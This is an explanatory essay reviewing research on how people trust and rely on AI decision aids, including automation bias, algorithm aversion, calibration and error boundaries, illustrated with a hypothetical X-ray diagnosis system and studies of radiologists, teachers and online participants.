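Another explanation, which Anthis and colleagues suggest, is that people tolerate an unhuman pattern of errors as long as they can recognize it. For example, people trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it cannot hold a conversation. In their experiment, a tool that failed on simple diagrams was about as predictable as one that failed on complex diagrams. They propose testing errors that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels.

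### Do newer models fail where people fail?

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux offer its results as an example rather than a general rule. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides a more recent comparison using 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a legal profession lead to "advocaat". Three people attempted each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 59.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting.

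The published results show how often each model failed on puzzles of different human difficulty, and how strongly a failure would favour the weaker model:

| People who solved the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol fails | GPT-4.1 fails | One failure favours GPT-4.1 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None of three** | 27.5% | 68.6% | 2.5 to 1 |
| **One** | 9.6% | 50.0% | 5.2 to 1 |
| **Two** | 6.6% | 31.4% | 4.8 to 1 |
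| **All three** | 4.7% | 21.1% | 4.5 to 1 |

How hard people find these puzzles clearly predicts Sol's errors. Sol failed almost six times as often on puzzles that nobody had solved as on those that everyone had. But human difficulty predicted the older models' errors about as well. For Sol, GPT-4.1 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the odds of failure were roughly eight times as high in the hardest group of puzzles as in the easiest.

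The difference from the TIMSS results may therefore have more to do with the task than with the age of the model. Van Noord and Voors found that both people and models did better when the answer was a common word, so they share at least one source of difficulty. School maths may have no such shared source, or newer models may have acquired one, and we can't tell which from the results on the Dutch puzzles.

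The right-hand column shows real data comparable to the radiologist example. As the ability model predicts, a failure on the easiest puzzles is stronger evidence that the solver is the weaker model than a failure on the hardest. But the gap between 4.5 and 2.5 is much smaller than the gap between 15 and 2, and a failure on the easiest puzzles is no stronger evidence than a failure on a puzzle that only one person solved. The figures are also rough, because the easiest group contains 57 puzzles and Sol's 4.7% failure rate amounts to fewer than three of them.

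On other tasks, how hard people find a question is a poor guide to how hard AI finds it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines studies of AI systems that mark short answers, and finds no reliable link between how well human markers agree on a question and how well the AI agrees with them, though agreement between markers is only one measure of difficulty. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answer correctly but GPT-4o often gets wrong.

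*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that almost every leading model at the time made mistakes on simple tests, even after researchers had removed faulty questions. In most of the original tests, though, faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent errors.

### Is projection a sensible rule?

If a system tends to fail where people fail, projection may be a reasonable rule rather than a bias. Dreyfuss and Raux take no side on this, but they accept that someone who knows little about how an AI works could rationally begin with how people would perform. The alternative is to learn about each task separately, which avoids false assumptions but takes longer. Asking the AI which tasks are hard for it may not save much time, since *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) concludes that language models are poor at identifying their own limitations.

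Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the X-ray system fails more often on scans that people find hard and that its failures are unrelated to human difficulty. If we average the failure rates for these two possibilities, a strong system would fail on 3.5% of easy scans and a weak one on 30%, so a mistake on an easy scan is evidence of a weak system by nearly 9 to 1. On hard scans the averages are 22.5% and 55%, or about 2.4 to 1. Even a doctor who is only half convinced that the system fails more often on scans people find hard should therefore take a mistake on an easy scan much more seriously than one on a hard scan.

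Even when a system's errors correlate with human difficulty, a mistake on an easy task isn't necessarily stronger evidence that the system is weak than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose a strong system fails on 3% of easy scans and 20% of hard ones, while a weak system fails on 9% and 60%. The weak system is three times as likely to fail on either kind of scan, so both kinds of failure are equally strong evidence of weakness. For an easy mistake to be more telling, the weak system's failure rate must be a larger multiple of the strong system's on easy scans than on hard ones. Among the Dutch puzzles that at least one person solved, GPT-4.1's errors followed human difficulty closely, but a failure on an easy puzzle was no better at distinguishing it from Sol than a failure on a hard one.

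Even where projection is sound, a mistake on an easy task after a long run of correct answers gives the doctor little reason to doubt the system's general ability. It may still be a good reason to suspect a narrower problem, such as trouble with children's scans. The ability model cannot represent such a problem, because it gives each performer only one level of ability. Users may overlook such problems too. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

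## Automation bias and errors that go uncorrected

People can lose confidence in a system only over errors they know about. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answers, but doctors rarely get to see them. If the X-ray system misses a child's pneumonia, the doctor may find out only when the child comes back sicker, or not at all. When nobody points out a system's errors, people often let them stand. A doctor who overlooks ten errors could still abandon the system over one obvious mistake, so this tendency can coexist with algorithm aversion, which looks like its opposite.

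### Automation bias and complacency

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, a doctor might read "no pneumonia" on the screen and sign the report without examining the lungs. The doctor may miss a disease because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission) or treat a healthy patient because the system wrongly flagged a disease (an error of commission).

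This definition depends on how someone reaches a decision, not on whether the decision is right. A doctor who signs 1,000 reports without looking at the scans shows automation bias every time, though about 980 of the readings are correct. A doctor who studies a scan and then sides with the system because it has the better record doesn't show the bias, even if the system is wrong. Researchers therefore can't measure automation bias just by counting the wrong answers that people accept.

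Complacency means monitoring a system too little. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, most definitions require that someone is monitoring an automated system, that they check it less often than they should, and that failures result. For example, a doctor is complacent if a hospital asks them to recheck one scan in ten and they stop doing it. If they recheck on schedule but see in each scan whatever the system reported, they may well be showing automation bias instead.

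It is hard to say how often someone should check a system's output. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to check a scan conclusively. If the system errs on 2% of scans, the doctor must check 50 scans on average to find one error, which takes over eight hours. If the system errs on 0.1%, finding one error takes about 167 hours. A doctor who checks less as the system improves may be spending their time well. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how much checking was worthwhile, which can't be determined from a missed error.

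### Why an error can stand

Suppose the system misreads a child's scan and the doctor keeps using it as before. The doctor may not have noticed the error. Or they may have found the reading odd but deferred to the system because it is usually right. Or they may have been sure it was wrong, corrected that one report and attributed the error to chance. An observer who sees only that the doctor still uses the system cannot tell which of these happened.

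Only the doctor who blames chance has explained the system's error. A doctor who never noticed it has nothing to explain, and one who deferred to the system probably thinks the mistake was their own. Deferring is often sensible, because the system is usually right when they disagree.

How to help the doctor depends on which of these happened. A doctor who didn't notice the error needs a reason to check children's scans more carefully. One who deferred to the system already had a doubt, and needs to know that doubts about children's scans are worth acting on. One who blamed chance needs to see that the system has also misread other children's scans.

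Researchers can learn more by asking people for their own answer before showing them the system's. Someone who then switches from a right answer to the system's wrong one has deferred to it, since they can't have simply failed to see the problem. Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether the system was wrong and, if so, why. Without that question, they can't identify anyone who noticed an error and excused it.

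### Looking for soldiers

Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that explaining an aid's errors restored trust in it, ran several experiments in which students searched pictures of terrain for camouflaged soldiers. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides of Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma. Some had no aid. Others had an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time and gave its answer before they gave theirs.

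Students were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. In another experiment by the same team, the figures were 37% and 15%. The researchers counted errors after wrong advice as misuse and errors after right advice as disuse. They concluded that misuse was more common, however accurate the aid was.

This doesn't show that the students relied on the aid too much, because anyone who gives an aid's advice any weight will err more often when it is wrong. A person who always followed the aid would make all of its errors and no others, and that would be the best policy for someone with no better information.

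The comparison also ignores how often the aid was wrong. If the rates of 27% and 13% applied at every level of accuracy, students would make these errors in 100 slides:

| Aid's accuracy | Errors after wrong advice | Errors after right advice | All errors | Errors if they always followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |
| **75%** | 6.75 | 9.75 | 16.5 | 25 |
| **90%** | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |

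Students did much better with the two weaker aids than they would have by following every answer. With the best aid, they would have done worse than by following every answer, and about four fifths of their errors would have come from rejecting good advice. At these rates, always following the aid is the better policy once the aid is right more than about 85% of the time (81% on the figures from the other experiment). So people can be more likely to err after wrong advice and still rely too little on a very good system.

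The error rates don't show why students went wrong after bad advice. A student who read that there was no soldier may have stopped searching and missed him. Another may have seen a suspicious shape but trusted the aid over their own judgment.

### When the aid answers second

By contrast, when Dzindolet and colleagues had students give their own answer before seeing the aid's, most refused to rely on an aid that outperformed them (83% in one study). Van Maanen's students who made their own prediction first also often kept it when the aid disagreed, although they thought the aid was more accurate.

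Several things could explain why the order matters. A student who sees the aid's answer first may search less carefully, or interpret a vague shape to fit. Students who answer first can compare the aid's answer with their own, and may count every disagreement as the aid's mistake. To change their minds, they would also have to admit their own error. But the order may not explain the whole contrast, because refusing to rely on an aid is a different measure from getting one picture wrong.

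These experiments are a good reason to doubt any claim that people generally trust automation too much or too little. Using the same kind of task, the same researchers found that bad advice misled students in one arrangement and that students rejected good advice in another. A hospital that shows doctors the system's reading as soon as a scan opens risks errors that they never notice, while one that hides the reading until they have written their own risks having them reject correct readings. Changing when the software shows its reading could replace one problem with the other without changing the doctors' opinion of the system.

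### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested something close to the X-ray example with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and some advice. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

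Both groups did far worse after wrong advice, and the supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. These results suggest that some of what looks like automation bias is a readiness to accept advice from anyone.

Gaube and colleagues called doctors "susceptible" if they went wrong in both of the cases where the advice was wrong, but two cases are very few to judge anyone by, and many of these doctors may just have been unlucky. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. For the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. The radiologists went wrong in about half of these cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of going wrong each time, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right.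 The same calculation for the other doctors, who went wrong 62% of the time, gives 39% and 14%. The actual figures are only slightly more extreme.

The results suggest both that doctors missed errors in the advice and that they deferred to it. Wrong advice hurt accuracy a lot in two cases where the disease was in a part of the chest that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Doctors who didn't know to look there probably noticed nothing wrong. But the radiologists rated wrong advice much lower than right advice, and doctors in both groups were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. Some may have had doubts and followed the advice anyway. Every doctor received advice on every case, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone.

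Doctors may also overlook evidence that arrives later. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors misjudged how well the treatment worked even when they saw results that contradicted the classification. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors still didn't realise it was useless. They did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study. Some of this error may have little to do with AI, since people often see benefits in useless treatments even when no AI is involved.

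Other research found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patients did.

The two findings are compatible. Gaube and colleagues looked at what happens when advice is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues looked at how well radiologists use an AI's predictions overall. Like the students with the 90% accurate aid, a radiologist can accept some bad advice and still reject so much good advice that they would do better to follow the system more often.

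### Harsh grades from an AI

Gaube and colleagues found no difference between advice from an AI and advice from a person, but Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found one in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a larger experiment. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2.

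Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points off. The average distances were:

| Version | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsh** | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Lenient** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

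The researchers describe the effect in the harsh version as a 22% larger gap, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics such as age and subject. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. By either measure, teachers who thought an AI had given the harsh grade corrected it less, but the effect was a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale.

For lenient grades, the source made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include the 0.30 points found for harsh grades. A combined analysis, in which the researchers report a significant difference between the two versions, is better evidence that harshness matters. Teachers also corrected less of the error in lenient grades than in harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them, and they corrected lenient grades from a colleague least.

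The teachers may have noticed the errors, despite the paper's title. They had a list showing which of the five answers were right, so anyone who read it could work out the fair grade. Goulas and colleagues chose this design to measure reluctance to overrule an AI rather than difficulty in spotting mistakes. Still, half the teachers finished the survey in about seven minutes or less, and no real student's grade was at stake, so some may have skimmed the list. The researchers didn't ask the teachers whether they thought the 5 was wrong.

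### Does a reputation for competence protect errors?

Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they considered it competent. As Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." After grading, teachers rated the original grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. The researchers estimated how much of the AI label's effect each rating explained. For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and responsibility for nearly half. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

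The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, so those who had left the 5 alone may have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. The paper also contradicts itself about the ratings. It explains the 73% by saying that teachers thought the harsh AI was more able than the harsh colleague, but elsewhere it reports that they rated the human as more able in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If teachers did think the human was more able, a higher opinion of the AI cannot be why they let its harsh grades stand.

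The teachers were unenthusiastic about AI grading, rating their willingness to let an AI grade at −1.03 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5. Yet they deferred to its harsh grades more than to a colleague's, much as the radiologists disparaged the AI's advice but followed it. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology, though the researchers warn that the differences between groups are uncertain.

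*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an experiment on explanations that provides more evidence about competence and responsibility. In it, 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw which features had led the AI to its answer. The researchers counted how often someone abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which excludes cases where the person had no idea that the AI was wrong.

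The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced the number of right answers that people gave up. But they also made people think the AI was more competent and bore more of the responsibility, and people who thought so gave up more right answers. The explanations had no comparable effect on how often people used the AI's right answers to correct their own mistakes. An explanation that makes the X-ray system seem more competent could therefore make its errors harder to challenge, unless it also shows the doctor which scans to doubt.

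Thinking that a system is competent is an attribution about the system, but it doesn't explain an error. A teacher who trusts the AI's ability may conclude that the 5 was fair and so see no error to explain. Neither experiment shows people recognising a machine's mistake and blaming it on chance.

### Does a long record of success hide the first failure?

A doctor who has seen the system read 500 scans correctly may have stopped paying attention by the time it makes a mistake. Early experiments on pilots' tasks provide some support for this. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. When people had other tasks to do as well, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting failures in the automation with constant reliability. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very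 efficiently with both kinds.

A system's reliability can be constant but mediocre, so constant reliability doesn't imply a long record of success. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes more direct evidence from an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People detected more of its failures when it was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who controlled the task by hand. This kind of experiment is hard to interpret because a system that fails more often gives its users more practice at spotting failures as well as more reason to expect them.

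*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) avoids that problem by using only one failure. Participants spent 30 minutes on a flight simulation. Some steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines at once, while others only monitored the engines. A third group did a simple task, watching for a visual signal. Participants doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the single failure of the automation than at noticing engine faults under manual control. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

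A failure in the last ten minutes follows a longer run of success, but it also comes when people are more tired. The other two groups help separate these two effects. People who only monitored the engines caught late failures as often as early ones, so a longer run of success was not enough to make them careless. People doing the simple visual task got worse over time, though they had no flight automation to grow confident in. Tiredness and competing tasks therefore seem to matter at least as much as the system's record. A doctor with sixty scans to read and a phone that keeps ringing is more likely to miss the system's first error than one with nothing else to do.

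These experiments lasted minutes, while a doctor might use the X-ray system for months before its first serious error. To test the effect of the record itself, researchers could give two groups the same amount of work, one with a system that makes no errors and the other with a system that makes several. Both systems would then make the same mistake at the same point. The researchers would also need to point out the earlier errors to everyone in the second group, since anyone who missed them might think the system's record was perfect.

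Even a doctor who never tires will find a system's errors harder to identify as the system improves, because a larger share of the disagreements between them will be the doctor's own mistakes. If the doctor is 90% accurate, the system is 99.9% accurate, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 101 of every 1,000 scans, and the system will be wrong in only about 1 of those. Deferring to the system every time would leave that error uncorrected, while overruling it every time would correct the error but add about 100 others.

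## Matching trust to the kind of task

A doctor who knew which scans the X-ray system tends to misread could defer to it on most scans and rely on a radiologist for the rest, rather than always deferring to it or always overruling it. To do that, the doctor would have to trust the system more on some kinds of scan than on others.

### Right on average and wrong everywhere

Besides calibration, or how well trust matches performance, Lee and See describe two ways trust can fit a system well or badly. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so it is poor if the system's capability varies widely but the person's trust hardly varies. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Trust has high functional specificity if it reflects what each part or mode of the system can do, and high temporal specificity if it follows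 changes in capability from moment to moment.

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on routine cases and 60% of the time on unusual ones, and a user handles equal numbers of each. The system's overall accuracy is 79.5%. If the user expects that accuracy on every case, their trust is calibrated on average, but it is 19.5 points too low on routine cases and equally too high on unusual ones.

This user will make poor decisions whether they are better or worse than the system overall:

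| User's own accuracy | What the user does | Accuracy | Accuracy if they followed the system on routine cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | Ignores the system | 90% | 94.5% |
| **75%** | Always follows the system | 79.5% | 87% |

The problem is harder to notice when the cases the system handles badly are rare. If the X-ray system misreads half of the children's scans and none of the adults', a doctor who expects it to be right 98% of the time underestimates its accuracy on adults by only 2 points but overestimates its accuracy on children by 48. Nearly every scan the doctor sees will seem to confirm the 98% estimate.

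Temporal specificity, which means adjusting trust as a system's capability changes over time, is easy to confuse with overreaction. If a scanner slips out of adjustment one afternoon, the doctor should trust the system less until someone fixes it. But a chance failure does not change the system's capability, so a doctor who trusts it less after every such failure is reacting to luck. The doctor therefore needs to identify the cause of an error to adjust their trust sensibly.

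People seem to differ in how well they adjust their trust. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed little. Being more trusting does not necessarily make people worse at detecting failures. In a 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of the failures of automation with constant reliability, while low scorers detected 19%.

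### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Users can misjudge this boundary. A doctor might distrust the system on all small patients, which is too broad, or only on babies, which is too narrow.

The researchers studied how people learn a boundary by having online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. A program called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Workers who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that computed the right answer but paid nothing. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random and did not expect workers to learn it, so workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong to earn money.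 They saw the result after every decision.

In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker realised that colour did not matter, and made few errors after about round 45. Even with immediate feedback and a perfectly regular fault, the worker's first idea of when Marvin failed was too narrow.

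Workers earned more when one description covered Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more features to consider. Learning was also harder when Marvin's errors were partly random. Workers still improved with practice if Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the description and never on others. But if it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action.

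The payments may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the description, accepting its advice on them earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right. Workers could ignore Marvin completely and lose very little. The study was also small, with 25 workers in each version. The researchers discarded the quarter who performed worst, which may have removed people who never worked out the pattern.

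Still, random failures would plausibly hide a capability gap. If the X-ray system also misread some adults' scans at random, the doctor would find it harder to notice that it did much worse on children's.

A system whose errors are easy to predict can be more useful than a more accurate one. If the X-ray system's 20 errors all involve children, a doctor who knows this can use a radiologist for those scans and end up with about 4 errors. A rival system that makes 15 errors at random would leave the doctor with all 15. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to weigh this kind of trade-off when they choose a model. They also warn about updates, citing their earlier finding that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse if it fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

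### Generalising from one answer to another

People use chatbots for so many kinds of task that they cannot learn by practice what a chatbot can and cannot do in each one, so they have to guess from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and estimated again. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

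For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change the participant's estimate for the other. People therefore do not treat every answer as a sign of general ability. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. For random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would affect expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would not affect those about arithmetic.

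People can reasonably guess from one correct answer that a model will get a related question right, and still be wrong. Meta's Llama 2 solved an economics problem about saving and spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly tracked which positions three people were playing in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

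Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it. One model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The user sees the second model do well and gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 right, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the first model.

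The researchers then compared eight real models, using BERT to simulate what people would expect of each. They scored how well these expectations matched the models' performance. GPT-4 had the best score when right and wrong answers mattered equally, 0.569 out of 1. But when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, it had the worst score, 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

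That is weak evidence that GPT-4 would do more harm. The two scores are very close, and they depend almost entirely on how confident the simulated people were that each model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. That confidence averaged a little over 60% for both models. Making fewer mistakes barely improves a model's score, so GPT-4 could have the worst score and still do the least harm. A safer conclusion is that people would be no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of weaker models.

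GPT-4 is long out of date, and people have had more practice with chatbots. Van Noord and Voors's Dutch word puzzles offer some hope that newer models fail in ways people can anticipate, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed much more often on the puzzles that people found hard. But the puzzles are only one kind of task, and nobody in the study had to predict Sol's answers.

### Errors on one task and trust on another

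Functional specificity requires a person to judge a system on each task separately. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether people do this. Their 611 participants played farmers who used sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. For the easy crop, participants received a hint that wind mattered a lot and temperature did not matter at all. They got no hint for the hard crop.

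Participants studied 20 past rounds, which showed an AI's predictions and errors for each crop, and then made 10 practice predictions with feedback. In the next 10 rounds, which counted towards their pay, they chose between their own prediction and the AI's for each crop separately. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was equally good on one crop but made large or persistent errors on the other.

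Even the best possible predictions were sometimes wrong, because the researchers added random variation to the water each crop needed. In one version, this caused small errors in most rounds. In the other, it caused no error in about 80% of rounds and larger errors in the rest. The share of predictions that participants left to the AI was:

| Crop and type of random error | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
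|---|---|---|
| **Easy crop, small frequent errors** | 46% | 35% |
| **Easy crop, large rare errors** | 52% | 41% |
| **Hard crop, small frequent errors** | 78% | 73% |
| **Hard crop, large rare errors** | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop made participants less willing to use the AI for the easy one, even though it performed as well on that crop as before. Errors on the easy crop did not make them less willing to use it for the hard one. In one version, use of the AI for the hard crop fell from 78% to 73%, which was not statistically significant, and in the other version it rose.

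One likely reason for the difference is that participants' own predictions were a decent alternative on the easy crop, while a quarter of participants had no confidence in their own predictions on the hard crop. The rise from 71% to 82% is harder to explain, and it surprised the researchers. Participants in that group rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall, but they had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop. Perhaps its good record on that crop looked better beside its poor record on the easy one. The rise appeared in only one of the two versions, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

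Errors on one task can reasonably affect trust on another. A doctor who has seen the system read only three children's scans should give some weight to its record on adults. But Erlei's participants had seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop, so its errors on one crop should have had little effect on their trust in its predictions for the other.

The spillover was also smaller than participants' general reluctance to use the AI. Even when the AI was good at both crops and its random errors were small, participants made 54% of the predictions for the easy crop themselves. Their predictions for that crop were off by an average of 7.8 units, while the AI's were off by 2.5.

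### People against a rational standard

Seeing an accurate prediction should never make a rational person's decisions worse on average, because they can ignore it whenever it adds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues used this standard to examine why an AI's predictions had not helped their 227 radiologists on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists had not simply ignored it, because their assessments of the chest X-rays moved closer to its predictions. (The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since many lung conditions have no definitive test.)

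The average includes both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent. For example, a radiologist who was rightly sure that a patient was healthy might start to doubt it after seeing the AI give a 40% chance of disease.

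Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with this equation:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before seeing it

For a rational radiologist, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was smaller because they tended to underweight the AI. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

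Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks pneumonia is three times as likely as not. The AI's evidence also favours pneumonia by 3 to 1. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, it adds nothing, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If it has picked up separate evidence, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as separate but gives it half its proper weight will reach odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%, in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would correct the second mistake but make the first worse.

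*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports another reason people underuse AI. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, so anyone who followed a prediction of 95% would be right 95% of the time. When the AI was this confident, participants did worse than they would have by following it. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly.

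These participants gave the AI's evidence about the right weight but gave too much to their own. Professional training may explain the contrast with the radiologists, who had better grounds for confidence in their own judgement than someone who had just done a quick web search. Underrating the AI and overrating oneself look the same to an observer, because both keep people too close to their first opinion, but they need different remedies. Evidence of the AI's accuracy could help with the first, while people who overrate themselves may need to see how often they are wrong.

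In an August 2026 version of their paper, the fact-checking researchers also estimated what would change if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The researchers calculated this from how participants responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, and no participants worked with Sol. If the estimate is right, people who keep overruling the newer model on this task could lose much more accuracy than they could gain.

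### Which remedies work?

One remedy is for the system to state its confidence in each answer. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. Participants were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's probability than when they had no AI help. A simpler signal with three levels, corresponding to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well. But the radiologists also saw probabilities, and they did not improve on average.

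Stated confidence is also useful only if it varies with the risk of error. If the X-ray system reported 98% confidence on every scan, that figure would be calibrated overall but badly misleading for every child's scan.

Separate accuracy figures for each kind of task should help people match their trust to the task. Agarwal's radiologists received figures on the AI's accuracy for various conditions, along with 50 example cases, and Erlei's participants could look up a chart of the AI's errors for each crop. Both groups still used the AI badly, but they might have done even worse without the figures. We can't tell from these studies whether the figures helped, because everyone had access to them.

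Someone also has to measure the system's accuracy on each kind of task. If a hospital tests the X-ray system on 100 random scans, about four will be of children, and the system will misread about two of those. The hospital will see the 2% overall error rate it expected. To measure accuracy on children's scans, it would have to deliberately test many more of them.

Practice with feedback helped Bansal's workers learn where Marvin failed, as long as the pattern was simple and fairly regular. But feedback does not seem to be enough to teach people how much weight to give a system. The fact-checkers learned the truth after every statement, and Erlei's participants had ten practice rounds with the right answers but still rejected many of the AI's best predictions. Practice may help even less in hospitals, because doctors often never find out which readings were wrong.

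Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's could stop them overlooking its errors, but the experiments with camouflaged soldiers suggest it may also make them reject good advice. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists read 50 patients' scans without the AI and then again with it, to see how its predictions changed each radiologist's mind. The study does not isolate the effect of committing first, because a second look at a scan can change an opinion by itself.

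A person's first answer may be more useful if a formula, not the person, combines it with the AI's answer. The researchers calculated that the best combination of a radiologist's unaided report and the AI's prediction would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, though, such a combination would have improved very little on the simpler approach of having people and the AI decide different cases.

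Dividing the cases between people and the AI has the best experimental support of these remedies. The AI decided the statements on which it was confident, and people decided the rest. This was the most accurate of the five arrangements when people also saw the AI's probability for their share of the statements, and almost as accurate when they did not. Calculations from the radiology experiment also support dividing the cases. For most patients, the best choice is either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, while a radiologist with the AI's prediction is rarely the best choice. Dividing the cases works well because nobody has to decide how much weight to give an AI's opinion against their own.

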